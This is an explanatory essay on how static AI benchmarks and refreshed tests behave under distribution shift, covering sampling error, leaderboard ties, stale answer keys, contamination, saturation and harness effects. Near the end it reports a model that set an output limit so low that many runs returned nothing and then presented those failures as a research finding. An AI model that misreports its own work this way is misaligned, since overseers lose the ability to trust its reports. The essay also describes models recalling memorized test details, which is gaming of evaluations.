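# Static benchmarks and self-generated tests when the data distribution shifts

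## What does a benchmark score estimate, and what can shift?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of items, each a question or task with a rule for scoring it, and the score is usually the share of items that a system got right. Developers quote this score when they release a model, and customers and researchers use it to decide which model is better. MMLU resembles an exam, with 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, while SWE-bench Verified gives systems 500 software engineering tasks to complete.

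Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the spread of benchmarks to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded two decades of research that made grand promises about machine vision and translation, and it wanted a way to check progress. It asked researchers to work on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and it scored their programs on data the programs had not seen. Modern benchmarks inherited their defined problem, shared dataset, scoring metric and public leaderboard from this approach. Most are also static, meaning that every system gets the same items, year after year.

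### The score as an estimate

A company choosing a coding system wants to know how it will do on next month's work, and the score on those 500 software tasks matters mainly as evidence about that. The target distribution is the range and mix of tasks on which one wants to know a system's performance. The benchmark items are a sample, and the score estimates expected performance on the target distribution, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of an electorate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions.

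According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, generalizing from the sample to the pool has three requirements. The test data must be independent of the systems under test, so that none of them has been trained on it. The items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough items.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also account for the chance selection of questions in the test.

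For a test on which each item is a pass or a fail, that luck has a simple measure. If a system passes a share $p$ of $n$ items, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how much the score would vary if someone drew a fresh set of $n$ items from the same pool. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, took a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in which two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. For a score of $p = 0.792$ on $n = 500$ tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 75.6% to 82.8%. Halving that width would take four times as many tasks.

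The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in real model results, the standard error was about three times as large as the formula gives.

A score with a small standard error can also mislead if the test items come from the wrong pool. Suppose system A passes 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while system B passes 85% and 60%. On a test with nine easy items for every hard one, A scores 85% and B scores 82.5%. For a user whose work is half easy and half hard, B is better, with 72.5% to A's 65%. Adding more items in the same nine-to-one mix would shrink the standard error but still put A ahead.

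This seems to be common. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks from which models passed which items. They then calculated how far the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the average distance was at least a tenth of the scale. This shows that many benchmarks weight some difficulties heavily. But an even spread is only the paper's neutral default for when nothing is known about the use, so whether the weighting is wrong depends on the user's actual workload.

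Many benchmarks weight every domain equally, but users encounter some domains far more often than others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence (2026)* analyzes this gap theoretically. In its baseline case, the average error that users experience, measured as a variance, is twice what the evenly weighted benchmark implies. The paper's preferred remedy is to weight each domain's score by how often users encounter that domain, which requires data on usage.

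Besides these sampling problems, a benchmark may have a problem with what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters (2025)* defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. For example, a thousand well-sampled logic puzzles might still be a poor test of "reasoning".

### What a leaderboard adds

A single score estimates a system's level of performance, for example that it passes about 79% of such tasks. A leaderboard sorts systems by score, which also implies that one system is better than another, but this order is more fragile than it looks.

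The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because the leading system probably owes its place partly to ability and partly to a set of items that happened to suit it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, ranked all 173 entries again each time, and estimated that the leading score was inflated by 0.9 points. The two leaders kept first place with probabilities of 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third-placed entry took it with probability 26.4%. The order within a top group of 13 entries could not be determined from the data. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

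Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reached much the same view by comparing the top ten entries in pairs. Huang counted an entry as a clear winner only if the gap was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs, 5 had a clear winner and 39 did not, while the result for the remaining pair depended on how much weight each code repository received. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

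In image recognition, model rankings have carried over to new datasets better than accuracy figures, which generally change. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web images to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Rankings of language models may be less reliable, according to the essay, because their makers train them on web data that outsiders cannot inspect, and because adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can reorder the strong ones.

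### What freezing the test buys

Despite these weaknesses, people use static benchmarks because anyone can rerun one later and check the published result. Freezing the test also lets people compare systems on the same items, so a difference between two scores cannot come from one system getting easier items.

Testing two systems on the same items also makes the comparison between them more precise. Suppose each score has the standard error of 1.8 points from the example above. If the systems took separate samples of items, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. If they took the same items, and their results correlated at 0.5 because the same items were hard for both, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 1.8. Tests with changing items lose some of this advantage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances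 in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, list consistency as a strength of static methods and reproducibility as a difficulty for tests with changing items.

### What can shift

The case for freezing a benchmark depends on its items continuing to represent the intended use. Distribution shift is a change between the test and that use, either in the mix of inputs or in their correct answers. If $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct answer, the distribution of pairs factors as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change.

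A change in $P(x)$ is a change in the mix of inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a shop's recommendation system that works well all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. In another of its examples, a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to do so in cartoons, where the labels mean the same thing but the pictures look different. The mix of answers can also change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs (2025)* mentions medical studies that recruit equal numbers of infected and healthy people, although the general population isn't balanced that way. An evaluator can often correct for a changed mix by reweighting the scores, but only if the test contains some items of every kind that matters, because an untested kind of task has no scores to reweight.

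A change in $P(y \mid x)$ means that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, and the criteria for diagnosing mental illness change over the years. In a benchmark, the correct answer to a question about who holds a certain office can change after an election. If the answer key still has the old name, the benchmark marks an up-to-date answer as wrong. Reweighting the examples doesn't fix this, so someone has to correct the answer key.

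Other changes affect the relation between the test and the systems being tested, while the tasks and answers stay the same. The best known is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a request to write a function that checks whether a number is prime. The training data may contain the identical sentence, or the test may differ only by a polite preamble. Both cases cast doubt on the independence that the statistics require, but researchers disagree about whether such light rewording should count as contamination, because it is hard to separate recall from reasoning in the result.

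Systems also get stronger. When nearly all of them score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer rank them, which is called saturation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once widely used to test new methods, accuracy has reached about 99.87%. A milder version of the problem can occur well below the maximum score. Sun and colleagues prove that if a system improves on tasks of a particular difficulty and the benchmark has no items at that difficulty, the improvement can go undetected no matter how often the test is repeated. New answer styles also cause problems, because a marking scheme designed for one-word answers works poorly when the correct answer comes at the end of a long explanation.

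Finally, the system itself may change with use. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that store experience in memory between sessions, revise their own instructions, or update their weights while answering. A score for such a system describes only the version that was tested. Deploying a system can also change its inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts making decisions based on footwear, all applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

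### Kinds of test, and who grades them

A dynamic benchmark is a test whose makers replace, regenerate or add items over time. Chen and colleagues define a static benchmark as a set of inputs, their expected outputs and a scoring function. Their definition of a dynamic benchmark adds a transformation that produces a new version at each date. The term covers several quite different practices.

A refreshed test uses new items, either taken from recent material or generated by rule. LiveBench, for example, uses questions from mathematics competitions of the past 12 months, and GSM-Symbolic fills templates with new values. An adversarially collected test is built in rounds. People look for cases that current models get wrong, developers build better models, and the search begins again. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the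 aim as a benchmark that gets harder as models improve.

In a self-generated test, one of the AI systems being evaluated writes the items. If one company's model writes questions that only other companies' models answer, the test is machine-written but not self-generated, and the model that wrote it has no score of its own to raise. Self-generated tests are attractive because they can be produced quickly. Yang and colleagues argue that experts cannot write tests fast enough to keep up with systems that keep revising themselves, and that such systems can overfit a fixed test.

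Writing a test and grading it are separate jobs, though discussions of self-evaluation often conflate them. A model can write a programming problem that software grades by running the submitted code. Human experts can write the questions and use a judge, which is an AI model that grades AI systems' answers. In some interview-style tests one model does both jobs, and Chen and colleagues note that the reliability of the result then depends largely on that model. The choice of grader can matter even when the test stays the same. AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for automatic judges, compares their verdicts on recorded runs of web agents with labels from human experts. When Huang used those labels to rank the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first by the experts' labels, while GPT-4o came first by labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

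Any test, whoever wrote it, can be judged on relevance, fairness and comparability. It is relevant if its items and answers match the current target distribution. It is fair if no system gains from having seen the items, written them or graded them. Its scores are comparable if 70% on this month's version means what 70% meant last year. A static benchmark keeps its scores comparable with almost no extra work, but its relevance and fairness become harder to defend as it ages. Replacing the items can help with both, though the new scores then have to be made comparable with the old ones.

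## How does a frozen leaderboard go wrong when the distribution moves?

A frozen leaderboard can go wrong in four ways. Users may bring a different mix of tasks, or the correct answers may change while the answer key does not. The test items can also leak into training data, and systems can improve until their scores bunch together at the top. Any of these can make the score a worse guide to performance on real work. They may or may not also put the wrong system first, which matters more to many users because they use the leaderboard to choose a system.

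### The mix of tasks changes

Suppose system A passes 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, while system B passes 80% and 60%. If a share $w$ of the tasks is routine, their expected scores are

$$S_A = 0.9w + 0.4(1-w), \qquad S_B = 0.8w + 0.6(1-w)$$

| Share of routine tasks | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 76% | A |
| 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | tie |
| 50% | 65% | 70% | B |

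If system A is 10 points better on routine tasks and system B is 20 points better on hard ones, B takes the lead once routine tasks are less than twice as common as hard ones. This can happen even if neither system is retrained and every answer in the key is still correct. A benchmark frozen at 80% routine tasks would keep showing A in front. A shift toward hard tasks seems especially likely when systems improve quickly, because people who trust a system with small jobs start giving it bigger ones.

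Leading models can change places when the mix of tasks changes. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks. A company that wanted only a programming assistant would have had reason to rank Fable 5.1 first.

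People disagree about how to choose a benchmark's mix of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks that choose domains by share of GDP, arguing that AI's effects are spread very unevenly across the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering. The same results might have produced a different winner if software tasks had made up a larger share of the benchmark.

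### Stored answers go stale

The correct answers to questions about the world often change over time. NQ-Open is a widely used set of questions that people had typed into Google. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) estimated that the correct answers to roughly 16.5% of them depend on when or where someone asks.

An outdated answer key can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system C answers 90% of questions correctly by today's facts, and system D answers 85% correctly by the facts of the year the benchmark's makers wrote the key. The answers to 10% of the questions have since changed. If C never gives an old answer, it gets no credit on those questions and scores 81%, while D still scores 85%. With a corrected key, C would score 90% and D only 76.5%, so the stale key turns C's lead of 13.5 points into a deficit of 4. In this example, D overtakes C once more than about 5.6%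 of the answers are out of date.

An item whose answer is out of date can look hard from the scores alone, because strong systems fail it. A better warning sign is that older systems pass it and newer ones fail. Benchmark writers can avoid some of the problem by putting a date in the question, such as asking who held an office in March 2024. The answer then stays correct, but the item tests knowledge of the past, which may not be what users need.

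Programming tasks depend less on current events, but scoring them requires a working software environment. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. For instance, a test may need network access, or software versions may clash. At worst, a system that passed everything else and failed all 16 would lose 3.2 points. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16.

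Other answer keys are wrong from the start, and freezing a benchmark preserves those errors too. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced verdicts on four benchmarks it had reviewed. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and four other benchmarks lacked enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Items leak into training

SWE-bench Verified is also the best-documented case of a benchmark spoiled by leaked items. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI built this version in 2024 from 1,699 tasks in the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed them, with three engineers on each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

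In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests reject correct work. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

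The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that only one particular way of writing the solution could pass. For example, the tests for a change to a diagram-drawing tool import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that were not in the description. One such description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

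About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a system could pass none of them on merit, the highest legitimate score would be about 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. The true limit could be higher, since OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible and a lucky guess could pass some of them, or lower, since the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, some of which may also be faulty. Epoch AI, which also labels the benchmark flawed, had earlier estimated its error rate at only 5% to 10%.

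OpenAI's second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software and inferred that the hidden tests would check for it.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task and its solution, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

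The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from this. The 31 nearly impossible tasks, which account for 6.2 points, give a rough idea. Some of those passes may have come from good guesses, but even a fraction of 6.2 points is a lot on a leaderboard where most record-breaking gains in 2025 were smaller than a point.

Memorized repairs and overly strict tests also make each other worse. On a fair test, a system that remembers the original repair has only a modest advantage over one that can work out its own. If the test accepts only the original function name, remembering it is almost the only way to pass. As models improve and solve the fair tasks, a growing share of the remaining difference between their scores can come from what they happened to see in training.

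*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a position paper, treats such failures as a structural consequence of fixing the test items while models train on much of the web. Its evidence is that scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fall sharply when someone reorders the answers, rephrases the question or adds irrelevant details. A model's score could fall because it memorized the items, or because it handles unusual wording badly even on items it has never seen, and the size of the fall can't distinguish the two. A static benchmark can also suffer less from leaks. SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommends, is static too, but the same questioning method found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory.

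### Scores saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead. The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, since models can all surpass people and still differ measurably from one another.

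The paper turns this into an index. It takes the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and divides the gap between them by the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the top five are exactly tied, $S$ is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, $S$ falls toward 0. In the paper, a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Of 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

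The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items $n$. Akhtar and colleagues replace $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A 500-item test then counts as if it had about 22 items. If the best model scores 80% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 75%, their formula gives an index of about 0.85, which is high saturation. With the real number of items, the index would be about 0.03, which is low. When they compared the two versions on all their benchmarks, the rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

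As the paper acknowledges, the index also can't reliably separate saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% gets a high value too.

Akhtar and colleagues then examined how saturation related to 14 properties of the benchmarks, including age, size, language, answer format and how the items were made. Age and size had the most consistent associations. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. But a larger test can also detect smaller differences, which is a real advantage.

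Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, while hiding the test data made no measurable difference. The paper's summary emphasizes the second finding more than the evidence justifies. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, there is good reason to expect private benchmarks to saturate eventually. Secrecy keeps the answers out of the training data, but models can still get better at the task, and developers can still practise on questions in the same format. The evidence also doesn't establish that expert curation caused the lower saturation, because crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older.

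Expert design seems at best to delay a benchmark's saturation. The paper names ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, among the expert-made benchmarks that had not saturated despite long exposure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement then reported 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, along with 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Cybersecurity tests in general have saturated quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks.

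Whether a benchmark is saturated can also depend on the harness, the software that presents the test to the model and carries out the model's actions. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation behind ARC-AGI recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. Epoch AI saw scores on SWE-bench Verified rise significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits. A leaderboard that freezes its items but lets the harness vary does not give every system the same test.

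Saturation can mean that a benchmark has served its purpose. If every good system reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, people can reasonably conclude that the problem is solved. But a saturated benchmark can be unreliable for ranking systems. Near the ceiling, most of the remaining errors may come from faulty items, and the ranking then depends on which system happens to agree with a faulty answer key.

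### Does the order survive?

A defender of static benchmarks can accept all this and still argue that what matters is the ranking, not the scores, and that a fresh test might lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the order. The best support for this comes from image recognition.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s researchers judged their models by accuracy on its fixed test images. By 2019 many suspected that the field had tuned its models to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, and improvements on the old test went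 with slightly larger improvements on the new one. If the field had merely been fitting the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old.

Much of the fall in accuracy came from a change in the mix of images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new images had been matched to the old ones for difficulty using a noisy measure of how readily people recognized each image. The noise let slightly harder images into the new set. After a correction for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Even a careful attempt to sample from the same distribution had missed it by enough to lower accuracy by about 8 points, though the ranking of models changed little.

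*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) moved much further from ImageNet, using noisy web images in 1,000 different categories. The ranking of model designs carried over to this dataset, both when the models were trained from scratch and when pretrained models were adapted to it. The size of each design's improvement over earlier ones also correlated strongly between the two datasets.

These results cover a favourable case. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same images, so no design could benefit from having seen the test. They also ranked designs rather than the finished products that customers choose between. The results therefore may not carry over to language models, for which the evidence is more mixed.

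*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared static and fresh tests of safety, privacy, hallucination and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). For the fresh safety items, a language model wrote harmful requests using a database of documented AI incidents. Automatic checks discarded unsuitable items, and the system then selected a set that was difficult, varied, unlike the static items and good at distinguishing between models. None of the models in the final ranking were used to build the test.

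The paper compares rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score near 0. Between the static safety leaderboard and the fresh safety test, $\tau$ was −0.016, so the static ranking was no better than a random order at predicting the fresh one. Google's Gemini 3 behaved safely on 93.1% of the static items but only 55.5% of the fresh ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked last of the 14 models in the main comparison on the static leaderboard, with 85.6%, but third on the fresh test, with 99.1%.

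Most of this disagreement arose because the leaderboard averaged two kinds of safety test. Seven of its nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. A model that refuses often gets lower marks on those two because it gives them little text to score, while a verbose model can do well on them. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, $\tau$ rose to 0.670, so the static and fresh rankings put about five in six pairs of models in the same order.

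This explanation is plausible, but it does not hold up equally well in every comparison. The paper repeated the analysis with HELM Safety, an independent leaderboard, on the 10 models that both leaderboards cover. HELM Safety's overall average correlated with the fresh ranking at 0.600 and its refusal-only average at 0.511, so separating the refusal tests did not help. On the same 10 models, the original mixed leaderboard reached 0.467, far above the earlier −0.016. The near-zero result therefore depends a good deal on which models are compared. It seems safer to conclude that a static safety ranking can carry over partly, and that mixing different kinds of test can make it much worse.

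Chance in how the items were generated probably does not explain the disagreement on safety, because separate runs of the pipeline ranked the models almost identically, with an average $\tau$ of about 0.93. On hallucination, the same four models held the top four places in the same order on both tests, but on privacy the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 dropped from second to eleventh.

Two rankings can correlate highly overall even when many close competitors swap places. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined this by changing which existing items counted. They looked for items that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal general ability. They kept the half with the least such bias and reweighted it so that each topic and each level of difficulty counted as much as before.

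Across five benchmarks, rankings on the reweighted items correlated with the original ones at 0.900 to 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order. But most pairs in so large a field are far apart, so almost any reasonable test would order them correctly. Among pairs that started within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% changed order in four of the benchmarks. The highest rate was on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the leaderboard order of these close pairs predicted their new order only slightly better than chance. Using fewer items explains part of this, but random subsets of the same size reversed only 11.4% to 25.2%. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more pairs than random ones did. No family gained consistently from the change.

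All these studies compare one test with another, whereas Epoch AI compared benchmark results with its own staff's work, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under study.

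The next round, in November, used newer models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, which included the two highest on the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

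Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons why benchmark scores don't match performance at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and the models did better at clearly defined jobs such as programming than at jobs that need judgment. Developers also sometimes train for the benchmark. Leading an index of many benchmarks did not mean that a model could do one employer's work to the required standard. The index may or may not still rank the models correctly for such work, since this finding concerns only how high they scored.

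### When to trust the order

For a change in the mix of tasks, a little algebra gives a usable rule. Let $d_k$ be the number of points by which system A beats system B on tasks of type $k$, with a negative number where B is better. Let $D$ be A's overall lead on the benchmark. If a share $m$ of the workload moves from some types of task to others, A's lead can shrink by at most

$$m\,(d_{\max} - d_{\min})$$

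So A is sure to stay ahead as long as $D$ is larger than this. In the example, A leads by 4 points at the benchmark's mix, and its advantage ranges from +10 on routine tasks to −20 on hard ones, a spread of 30. The order can change once $4/30$, or 13.3%, of the workload has moved from routine to hard, which reduces the routine share from 80% to two thirds. If A's lead were only 1 point with the same spread, a 3.3% move would be enough. If A were even slightly better on every type of task, no mix of those types could put B ahead.

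A leaderboard that publishes results by type of task gives users much more information than one that publishes only an average. They can see whether the leader is ahead on every type and, if it isn't, reweight the results to match their own mix of tasks. This assumes that the benchmark contains every type of task that matters and that the results for each type are sound.

Stale answers are the easiest fault to fix, because someone can correct the key and rescore the stored responses. Contamination is harder, because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on. The ranking still holds if the leak helped every system about equally, or if the leader's margin is larger than any leak could explain. Testing the systems on new items, which the makers of refreshed tests supply, is one way to check. Rescoring can't fix saturation, because the differences between the best systems are smaller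 than the test can measure.

Without such checks, the evidence supports trusting a static leaderboard to separate strong systems from clearly weaker ones on tasks like those in the test. It gives little reason to trust the order of two systems a point apart. When a leaderboard averages unlike tests, as the safety leaderboard does, even a system with a wide lead on the average may not lead on a given test.

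## What do regularly refreshed tests fix, and what do they cost?

A regularly refreshed test gets new items or new answers before the old ones become unreliable. Test makers can write items from newly published material, draw them from a large secret bank, rewrite old items, or keep the questions and recompute the answers. Each method protects against only some of the shifts that make a frozen test unreliable, and each reduces the comparability that makes frozen tests useful.

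### New items from new material

LiveBench, released in 2024, is an early example for language models. Its makers regularly add questions from recent sources. The title of their paper first described the test as "contamination-free" and later as "contamination-limited". The weaker claim is right because a question is new only to models whose training ended before it appeared.

A test item's release date seems to matter. *The Illusion of Mastery*, an essay on evaluation from ICLR Blogposts, cites results from LiveCodeBench, a programming test that records when each problem was released. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on problems released after their training data ended. Leaks of earlier problems into the training data would explain this, though the later problems may also have been harder.

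*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, which automatically builds a new test every six months from papers recently posted to the preprint server arXiv, in eight fields. A program picks random passages, discards any that are too short or full of formulas, and turns each of the rest into a multiple-choice item in one of three ways. It shuffles the passage and asks for the right order, blanks out sentences and asks where each one belongs, or removes the last sentence and asks the model to pick it out from three similar ones. No AI model writes the items. Liang and colleagues keep them secret until the models have taken the test, then publish them and mark them as expired.

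Refreshing the test with new papers prevents contamination as long as the papers are newer than the model's training data, a condition that is easy to miss. The 2024b round uses papers from April to September 2024, but its results include models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models may have been trained on the papers, and a model that has memorized a passage can recall the order of its sentences.

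Using newer items also doesn't make a test resemble real use. Few people need an AI system to put the shuffled parts of a physics paper back in order. The ArxivRoll rankings correlated at 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the type of item, with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This suggests that ArxivRoll measures something people care about, but the two rankings can still differ considerably.

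Some of the scores seem to reflect the answer format more than reading ability. In the 2025a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3% on items where guessing would earn about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, scored 0.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.0%. Liang and colleagues describe a limit of 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer and strict matching of the expected format, so models that reason at length may have reached the limit before giving an answer.

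Liang and colleagues also use ArxivRoll to estimate how far public benchmarks overstate ability. For a public test and an ArxivRoll test in the same field, with scores $p$ and $c$, they calculate

$$2 \times \frac{p - c}{p + c}$$

and treat a high value as a sign of contamination or overfitting. A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on ArxivRoll gets 0.67. But the public tests include MMLU, and a model that had never seen its exam questions could still find them easier than reordering sentences. The measure can't separate a leak from a difference between the tasks.

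### Fresh draws from a secret bank

A test maker can also write a very large number of items in advance and show each system only a few. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) started with 78,009 Chinese university exam questions that graduate students had screened. A language model then produced variants, for example by turning a four-option multiple-choice question into four fill-in-the-blank questions, which brought the bank to more than 220,000 questions.

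Each model gets its own random sample of 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of 10 disciplines. The system removes the answers, sends the questions in a set order and doesn't accept second attempts. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 3, and the total becomes a score out of 100.

A developer who logged all 1,000 questions would have less than half a percent of the bank, so the log would help little on the next draw. But the combined logs from ten models with three draws each could expose 30,000 questions, or about 14% of the bank, and many of the remaining questions would be variants of those.

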